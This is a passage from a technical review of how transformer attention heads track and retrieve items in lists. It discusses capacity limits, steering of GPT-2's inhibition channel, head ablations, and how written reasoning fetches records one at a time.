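These results matter for lists when no small set of features determines the choice, so the model has to compare items in full detail. They matter less when the task is to pick the third object or a fruit, because a few directions may be enough to represent the criterion.

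### What more heads add

Extra heads can help GPT-2's pointer in three ways. If two inhibition heads write along the same direction, their signals add up and widen the score gap. Writing along different directions instead gives the pointer more dimensions, which leaves more room for the regions. The heads could also divide the repeated objects among themselves, so that each averages over fewer of them. The four inhibition heads can write to up to 256 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the number of heads does not limit the pointer to three dimensions.

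Adler's theory describes a different benefit, for relations stored in a layer's weights. The vocabulary has m items, and in the simplest version each item has one fixed partner. Given any selection of items, the layer must find each one's partner if it is present. Here m counts the relations the layer has learned, not the items in the prompt. If the layer can separate right pairs from wrong ones across the whole vocabulary, it can also do so in any list, because leaving items out only removes competitors.

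He measures the layer's size by its total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the dimensions per head. If the residual stream has D dimensions, this total has to grow roughly as (m/D) · log m. In single-layer models trained on lists of 16 items, the smallest total that reached an F1 of 99% was about 1.19 times (m/D) · log m.

Splitting the key dimensions among several heads helps when there are more items (m) than dimensions in the stream (D), because the items' vectors then have to overlap. In Adler's construction, each head picks up noise from all the items it handles. A single head handling every item needs about (m/D)² · log m key dimensions, while m/D heads that divide the items among them need about (m/D) · log m in total. If there are eight times as many items as stream dimensions, the single head needs about eight times as many key dimensions as the smaller heads combined.

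This comparison holds for one way of setting the weights, and a better single-head design may exist, but trained layers behaved similarly. Single heads often failed to reach 99% at any size Adler tried, while several heads with 5 to 24 dimensions each succeeded. Multiple heads also had an advantage in a full transformer layer that used GPT-2's word vectors. The advantage depends on either applying softmax to each head separately or taking the highest score from any head. If a layer added up the raw scores instead, its heads would act as one wide head.

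The theory fits Elhage and colleagues' explanation of why a signal might use only a few directions, since a layer also has to use its key dimensions for all the relations it has stored.

### A limit in bits

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, offer a formula for how much information an attention layer can read. They studied why models lose track during long series of exact steps, such as swapping neighboring items in a sequence. For H heads with d dimensions each and a text of L tokens, their limit in bits is proportional to

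H · log₂(L) · √d

The middle factor is the number of bits needed to specify one of L positions. The square root stands for the number of directions in a head's output that can carry distinguishable information. Guo and colleagues state that they assume this square root rather than derive it from their other premises. They also assume that the heads carry nearly independent information and that together they carry no more than the sum of what each carries alone. They measured a correlation of only 0.08 between the values of different heads, which makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

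Multiplying the last two factors is also questionable. It assumes each output direction can read from a different position, but a head applies the same attention weights to all its output directions.

Even if the formula is right, the capacity it gives is far too large to explain a limit at ten items. Guo and colleagues use rough guesses about GPT-4o's architecture to get a capacity of about 18,425 bits, while identifying one arrangement of 16 items takes 44.3 bits. For one layer of GPT-2 small, with 12 heads and a maximum of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 960 bits if the constant is one, while picking one of 20 objects takes 4.3 bits. Guo and colleagues conclude that total capacity does not limit the models they tested, and attribute the failures to errors that become more likely at each step.

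### Recalling 512 pairs

Training a model directly on recall shows more clearly what attention can do. *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of attention and compares it with existing ones. Its softmax model has one layer with 22 heads, each with only 12 key dimensions. The model reads up to 512 pairs of words, then 64 distractors from the same vocabulary, then must give the partner of each of eight cue words. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

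The researchers ran the same test with linear attention, which adds the key-value pairs from all positions together in one matrix per head. Because it doesn't store the pairs separately, they interfere with one another.

| Pairs | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 128 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 256 | 100% | 65.2% |
| 512 | 100% | 34.0% |

Linear attention does seem to run out of dimensions. Dennis and colleagues estimate that its 22 heads, with 12 key dimensions each, can hold 264 associations before interference becomes substantial. Every position in the prompt adds one association, so a prompt with 64 pairs adds 208 and a prompt with 128 pairs adds 336. Accuracy starts to fall about where they expected.

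Such estimates depend on what the model has to recover. According to *Attention as Conditioning* (2025), the number of items an attention state can hold differs by one power of the key dimension depending on whether the model must reconstruct a stored value accurately or only identify the right one among those stored.

The softmax result shows that a limit near ten items comes from what a particular model has learned, not from attention as such. But the task was easier in some respects than most list tasks. Dennis and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of pairs and tested it on that number. Each question repeated the cue exactly, so the model did not have to work out which item was missing or fitted a description. The model also received both words of a pair at a single position, so it did not have to copy the cue to its partner's position first, which is very hard to do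 in one layer.

That last difference may help explain an apparent conflict with Ravulapalli and Chadha, whose directly trained transformers were larger but learned to handle only about 3.7 pairs. That figure is based on how often training succeeded at each list length, so it probably reflects the difficulty of learning the procedure more than a lack of room for the pairs.

### Does crowding predict the errors?

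Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether crowding explains the mistakes of ordinary language models. They first compared how different models represent the entities in a list. In models with higher k*, the paper's measure of capacity, the entity vectors tended to spread over more directions and overlap less. The correlation between k* and the number of directions was 0.64 across 29 models.

This seems to support crowding, but the models come from only ten families, and models in the same family tend to be alike. Once the researchers accounted for this similarity, the difference in the number of directions between older and newer models could have been due to chance. The script that produced the measurements is also lost, so the researchers cannot confirm which tokens the vectors came from.

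In a second test, the researchers tried to predict, separately for each of seven models, which questions the model would get wrong from the entity's place in the list and from the overlap between entity vectors. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than chance, and 1 means they are perfect.

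Position alone reached between 0.593 and 0.843, depending on the model. Adding overlap barely changed the result, by between −0.0005 and +0.0048. Overlap also did not predict which wrong answer the model would give. The model gave the most similar competitor's answer in 12 to 19% of errors, compared with 20% expected by chance.

This is good evidence against the idea that models fail because the entities' vectors are too similar overall. It does not rule out crowding in the few directions that a particular head reads, because two vectors can differ clearly overall but be very similar along those directions, or the reverse.

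The strong effect of position is also compatible with a crowded pointer. If the pointer represents a place in the list and some places have smaller regions than others, position will predict the errors. But the pattern does not match the blurred middle that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. These models did best on early items, and their accuracy did not rise again at the end of the list. Their wrong answers also came from neighboring positions no more often than chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha placed 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, which might explain why the last items had no advantage.

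### Lost items and failed lookups

An accuracy curve cannot show whether the model has lost the item or only failed to look it up. Ravulapalli and Chadha prove this with a simple model. Let s be the probability that the right value is still stored, and let a now be the probability that the model finds it if it is. If either step fails, the model guesses, with a probability b of being right. Its accuracy is then

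p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

If accuracy is 52% and guessing would score 4%, then s · a must be 0.5. The model may have lost half the values and found all the rest, or it may have stored everything and failed in half its lookups. Both steps could also succeed about 71% of the time. Measuring more list lengths does not help tell these explanations apart, since any curve that fits one fits the others equally well.

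In a transformer, the tokens of the list stay available to later layers, but the model may never have linked an entity to its value, or the link may be too weak to use. The link may also be stored at the value's position, as in the reflexive mechanism, so it may exist even when the value can't be found in the entity's own vector.

Interventions can show whether an error occurred because the item was unavailable or because the lookup failed. If a researcher changes only the pointer at the final token and the model then answers correctly, the item must still have been available. By this test, most of GPT-2's errors on three-object lists are failed lookups, because setting its inhibition channel by hand corrects them.

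## How much longer a list can a model handle when it is steered?

When researchers set GPT-2's inhibition channel by hand, the model no longer has to work out which object is missing. Comparing its accuracy with and without this intervention at different list lengths shows how much a better pointer helps.

### Setting the pointer by hand

Merullo and colleagues used their map of the three inhibition components as a lookup table. When the missing object was third in the list, they set the components to a point in the region for third objects and let GPT-2 small finish the prompt. This gives the model the object's position, but it still has to attend to that object and copy the word.

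With three objects, steering raises accuracy from 64% to 86%. With eight, the steered model reaches about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model scores with four. Merullo and colleagues say that steering doubles the number of objects the model can handle, since the steered model does about as well with N objects as the unmodified one does with N/2. The gain is smaller on the longest lists, which they take as a sign that the channel has reached its capacity.

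Whether steering doubles capacity depends on the accuracy required. At 50% accuracy, steering raises capacity from about four objects to about eight. At 90%, the model fails with or without steering even on three objects, the shortest list in the test. The figures of four and eight are rough because there are only 250 prompts for each list length.

The steered scores may also be somewhat too high. The researchers ran every setting in the grid on all 250 prompts and describe no separate test prompts, so they probably used the same prompts to choose the settings and to score them. With eight objects, only about 31 of the 250 prompts have the missing object in any given position, and a score on 31 prompts has a standard error of about nine points. If 20 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 17 points better than it is.

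This bias would be much smaller if the researchers picked the points using the mover head's average attention, which the map records, rather than the model's answers. Merullo and colleagues say only that the setting depends on the index of the correct answer. With three objects, each position has about 83 prompts, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole 22-point gain.

### Why the steered model still makes mistakes

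The steered GPT-2 is wrong 14% of the time with three objects and 49% of the time with eight. The researchers supply the right index in both cases, so these errors can't come from the model failing to work out which object is missing. They must come from an imprecise pointer, the head that reads it, or a later step.

A pointer can be imprecise because it uses one setting for every prompt in which the missing object has the same position, while the borders between regions probably shift a little from prompt to prompt. This matters most for longer lists, where the wedges are narrow.

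The mover head may also score the right object too little above the others. If the right object's score is 1 higher than each of the others, for example, it gets 58% of the attention on a three-object list but only 28% on an eight-object list.

A wrong guess by GPT-2 could still interfere with the right index, because head 7.3, the fourth inhibition head, continues to write its usual signal, and other routes to the mover head may also remain open. Merullo and colleagues measured both where the mover head attends and what the model predicts, but they do not report how many wrong answers the model gave while the mover head attended to the right object. That count would show how many errors arise after the mover head finds the right object.

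Better steering could probably raise GPT-2's scores further. The map covers only three components on a coarse grid and follows a single mover head, though the researchers found that the choice of head made little difference. A finer grid, a fourth component or a setting fitted to each prompt might do better. The direction that Makelov and colleagues trained on the two-name task also outperformed the channel.

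The method is not a practical fix either, because someone has to know the position of the missing object before setting the channel. A program with that knowledge could copy the word from the list without using GPT-2.

### Strengthening the model's own signal

A practical method has to work with information the model already has. Merullo and colleagues came closer to this by editing weights in Pythia-160M. They added the finished inhibition component to earlier training checkpoints at one, three and ten times its normal strength. Adding the component strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

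The added component takes its input from the edited model's own activations and isn't given the name to avoid. It can therefore help only if the earlier copy already represents the repetition along the direction the component reads. If that representation marks the wrong name, a stronger signal makes the mistake worse.

The researchers measured the effect of weight editing by the inhibition score on two-name prompts. In their abstract, they mention weight editing alongside better performance on the Laundry List task, but the accuracy gains they report come from setting activations. The experiment therefore does not show whether an edited Pythia could handle a longer list.

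In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) multiply a model's activations at chosen layers and tokens by learned numbers while it runs, which can strengthen, weaken or reverse the signals already there. Training rewards numbers that change the model's answer, leave the probabilities of unrelated words alone and alter few places in the model. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, scaling the residual stream at each layer and token takes 912 learned numbers, while adding a learned vector at each of those places takes about 1.46 million.

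On two synthetic tasks, scaling activations changed the answers about as well as adding vectors did. A variant calculates the multipliers from the activations, so it also works on prompts that differ in length and in where the right answer appears. But each task has only two competing answers (one is the two-name task), so the results don't show how well scaling works on longer lists.

Research on re-ranking, or sorting search results by relevance, deals with more candidates. Some re-rankers put the question and all the documents into one prompt and score each document by how much attention the model gives it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) selects the attention heads that attend most to the right document on examples with realistic distractors. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) also penalizes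 heads for attending to irrelevant documents. The heads it selects are mostly in the middle layers, so the re-ranker can skip some other layers, which saves time and memory with little loss of accuracy. The rankings can still depend on how the instruction is worded.

*ReAttn* (2026) adjusts the attention scores without any training. It gives less weight to words that occur in many of the documents and evens out attention that is too concentrated. With Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the average nDCG@10, a measure of how good the top ten results are, from 46.5 to 47.3. Combined with query-focused heads, it raised the score from 48.6 to 49.3. Evening out attention makes it less sharp, which is the opposite of what the remedies for dispersion do.

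These averages do not show whether the gain grows or shrinks as more documents compete, so they are not enough to judge the effect on capacity. Veličković and colleagues tested their adaptive temperature on growing sets of items, but the gains were small.

### Fetching one item at a time

A model that writes out its reasoning can work through a list in several steps. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how this works in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They scattered short records, each giving a city's audit score, through unrelated essays. In one test, the model had to return the record at a given position, such as the seventh of ten. In another, some records were about flowers, and the model had to count the records of one kind. The prompts were about 10,000 tokens long, and each model either answered immediately or reasoned in writing first.

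| Task | Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a given record among ten | Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 97.7% |
| Find a given record among ten | Gemma-4-E4B | 26.3% | 78.0% |
| Count the records of one kind | Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 96.0% |
| Count the records of one kind | Gemma-4-E4B | 30.3% | 61.7% |

Copying one of the ten records at random would be right 10% of the time, so Qwen3-8B hardly beats guessing when it answers immediately. But the records are far apart in a long text, and the model might do better with ten items in a compact list.

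Both of these tests use ten records. In their main experiment, Shan and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 20 and asked for the total. They shortened the essay text as they added records, so the number of records could change without changing the passage length. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of immediate answers across 12 models or pairs of models was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Across all counts and passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 points, depending on the model.

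Counting requires every item, so this decline does not show how long a list can get before a model fails to pick one item from it, but the two limits may have related causes. Shan and colleagues measured how hard neighboring counts were to tell apart at the final token by dividing the variation among prompts with the same count by the distance between the averages for neighboring counts. Neighboring counts were about eight times harder to tell apart near ten than near one, mainly because the averages were closer together. The labels for middle groups seem to move closer together in a similar way in the experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The analysis by Shan and colleagues was exploratory and does not show that the models use the differences it measured.

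Steering did not help here. A simple linear formula applied to the activations at a record could predict how many records the model had passed, but pushing the activations along the formula's direction did not reliably change the answer. In ten prompts with three records each, pushing towards a higher count changed Qwen3-8B's answer seven times across two layers, and six of those changes were from 3 down to 2. Gemma-4-E4B's answers never changed.

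### How the written list replaces a harder pointer

Some heads attend from the final token to most of the records at once when the models answer immediately. If the models write a list first, some heads attend mainly to the next record just before the model writes it. In one Qwen3-8B example with ten records, about 90% of one head's attention to the records went to the next one.

The model therefore still picks one item at each step, but the pointer only has to identify the next record. The model probably doesn't need a separate signal for each place in the passage, because it can tell how far it has got from the list it has written so far. The same heads can then be reused for every item, so a longer list takes more steps but doesn't need more heads.

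To test whether the written items guide the next step, Shan and colleagues copied the activations of one item into the item before it. If the sixth item's activations replace the fifth's, a model that relies on them should skip the sixth record and continue with the seventh. Qwen3-8B skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 21 of 30. When the researchers put back the model's own activations instead, Qwen never skipped ahead and Gemma did so in two trials. After skipping, the models nearly always continued to the correct next record without further intervention.

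The copied activations contain the city's name as well as its place in the list. The model may therefore look for "the record after Oslo" or for "the seventh record", and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The lists in these tests had no numbers, so the models could not read the next number from the text.

The total comes from the written reasoning. Once the reasoning was complete, setting the activations of the original records to zero left counting accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma-4-E4B. Setting the activations of the written reasoning to zero cut accuracy to 1% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Gemma-4-E4B.

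### Switching off the heads that fetch items

Shan and colleagues also ablated the heads that attend to the next record. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, and ablated random heads from the same layers as a control. The table shows how much the failure rates rose, in percentage points.

| Failure | Model | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not name the next record | Qwen3-8B, 128 heads off | 60 | 10 |
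| Does not name the next record | Gemma-4-E4B, 6 heads off | 80 | 6.7 |
| Gives a wrong total | Qwen3-8B, 128 heads off | 100 | 36.7 |
| Gives a wrong total | Gemma-4-E4B, 6 heads off | 100 | 56.7 |

The totals are weaker evidence because the heads stayed off for the rest of the output, and turning off even random heads often spoiled the answer. Naming the next record tests fetching more directly. Qwen3-8B named the right next record 10.9% of the time with 128 selected heads off, compared with 98.1% with random heads off. For Gemma-4-E4B, with eight heads off, the rates were 44.7% for selected heads and 87.9% for random ones. Each of these figures comes from only ten prompts per model, but the test of finding a given record among ten used 83 prompts for Qwen and 94 for Gemma.

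Qwen3-8B spreads this work across more heads than Gemma-4-E4B does. In the counting task, Gemma named the next record in only one of ten cases when a single head in layer 30 was switched off. Qwen still succeeded in at least nine of ten with 64 of its 1,152 heads off, and in four of ten with 128 off. When Shan and colleagues switched off small groups of Qwen's heads, some later heads attended more strongly to the right record, like the backup heads in GPT-2. They did not test whether this compensation preserved Qwen's accuracy.

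Immediate answers depend on particular heads too. Switching off 32 of them in Qwen3-8B changed its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads. In Gemma-4-E4B, switching off six heads changed the answer by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

### What the extra steps cost

Each step is another chance to miss a record. If every step fails independently with probability γ, a model gets through N steps without an error with probability

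(1 − γ)^N

With a failure rate of 1%, this formula gives 90% for ten records and 82% for twenty. With a rate of 5%, it gives 60% and 36%. Shan and colleagues added a constant chance of failure to the formula and fitted it to the models' median accuracy. When they left out one count at a time, the fitted formula predicted the missing values with a typical error of 3.6 points. The good fit does not prove that the steps fail independently, since the data contain only the final totals.

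The failure rate also rises with the length of the text. After written reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly in all 30 of the 1,000-token passages but in only 43.3% of the 20,000-token passages. At least in this model, written reasoning therefore makes up for a longer list better than for a longer text.

Reasoning also takes more output, and the models were allowed 4,096 tokens for it, compared with 64 for an immediate answer. It can lower accuracy when the list is very short. With one record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 cases when it answered immediately and in 14 of 30 after reasoning. In 12 of the 16 failures after reasoning, the model reached the output limit, and nine of those 12 outputs contained repeated phrases.

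Asking for a plain list can give much of the same benefit. Shan and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning mode and told the models to write each record on its own line, without numbers, and then give the total. On 300 passages with one to ten records, Qwen3-8B produced a complete list and the right total 297 times, and Gemma-4-E4B did so 229 times.

Training on such lists has a similar effect in very small models. The researchers trained two four-layer transformers to count certain letters in scrambled text. The one that learned to list the matching letters before giving the count reached 95% accuracy, while the other stayed at 21%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

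Listing the relevant items one by one suits tasks in which the model can recognize each item without comparing it to the others. Choosing the best of many plausible diagnoses also requires comparing them, which listing does not do. This may be why, in Lin and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning helped less than splitting the list into small groups.
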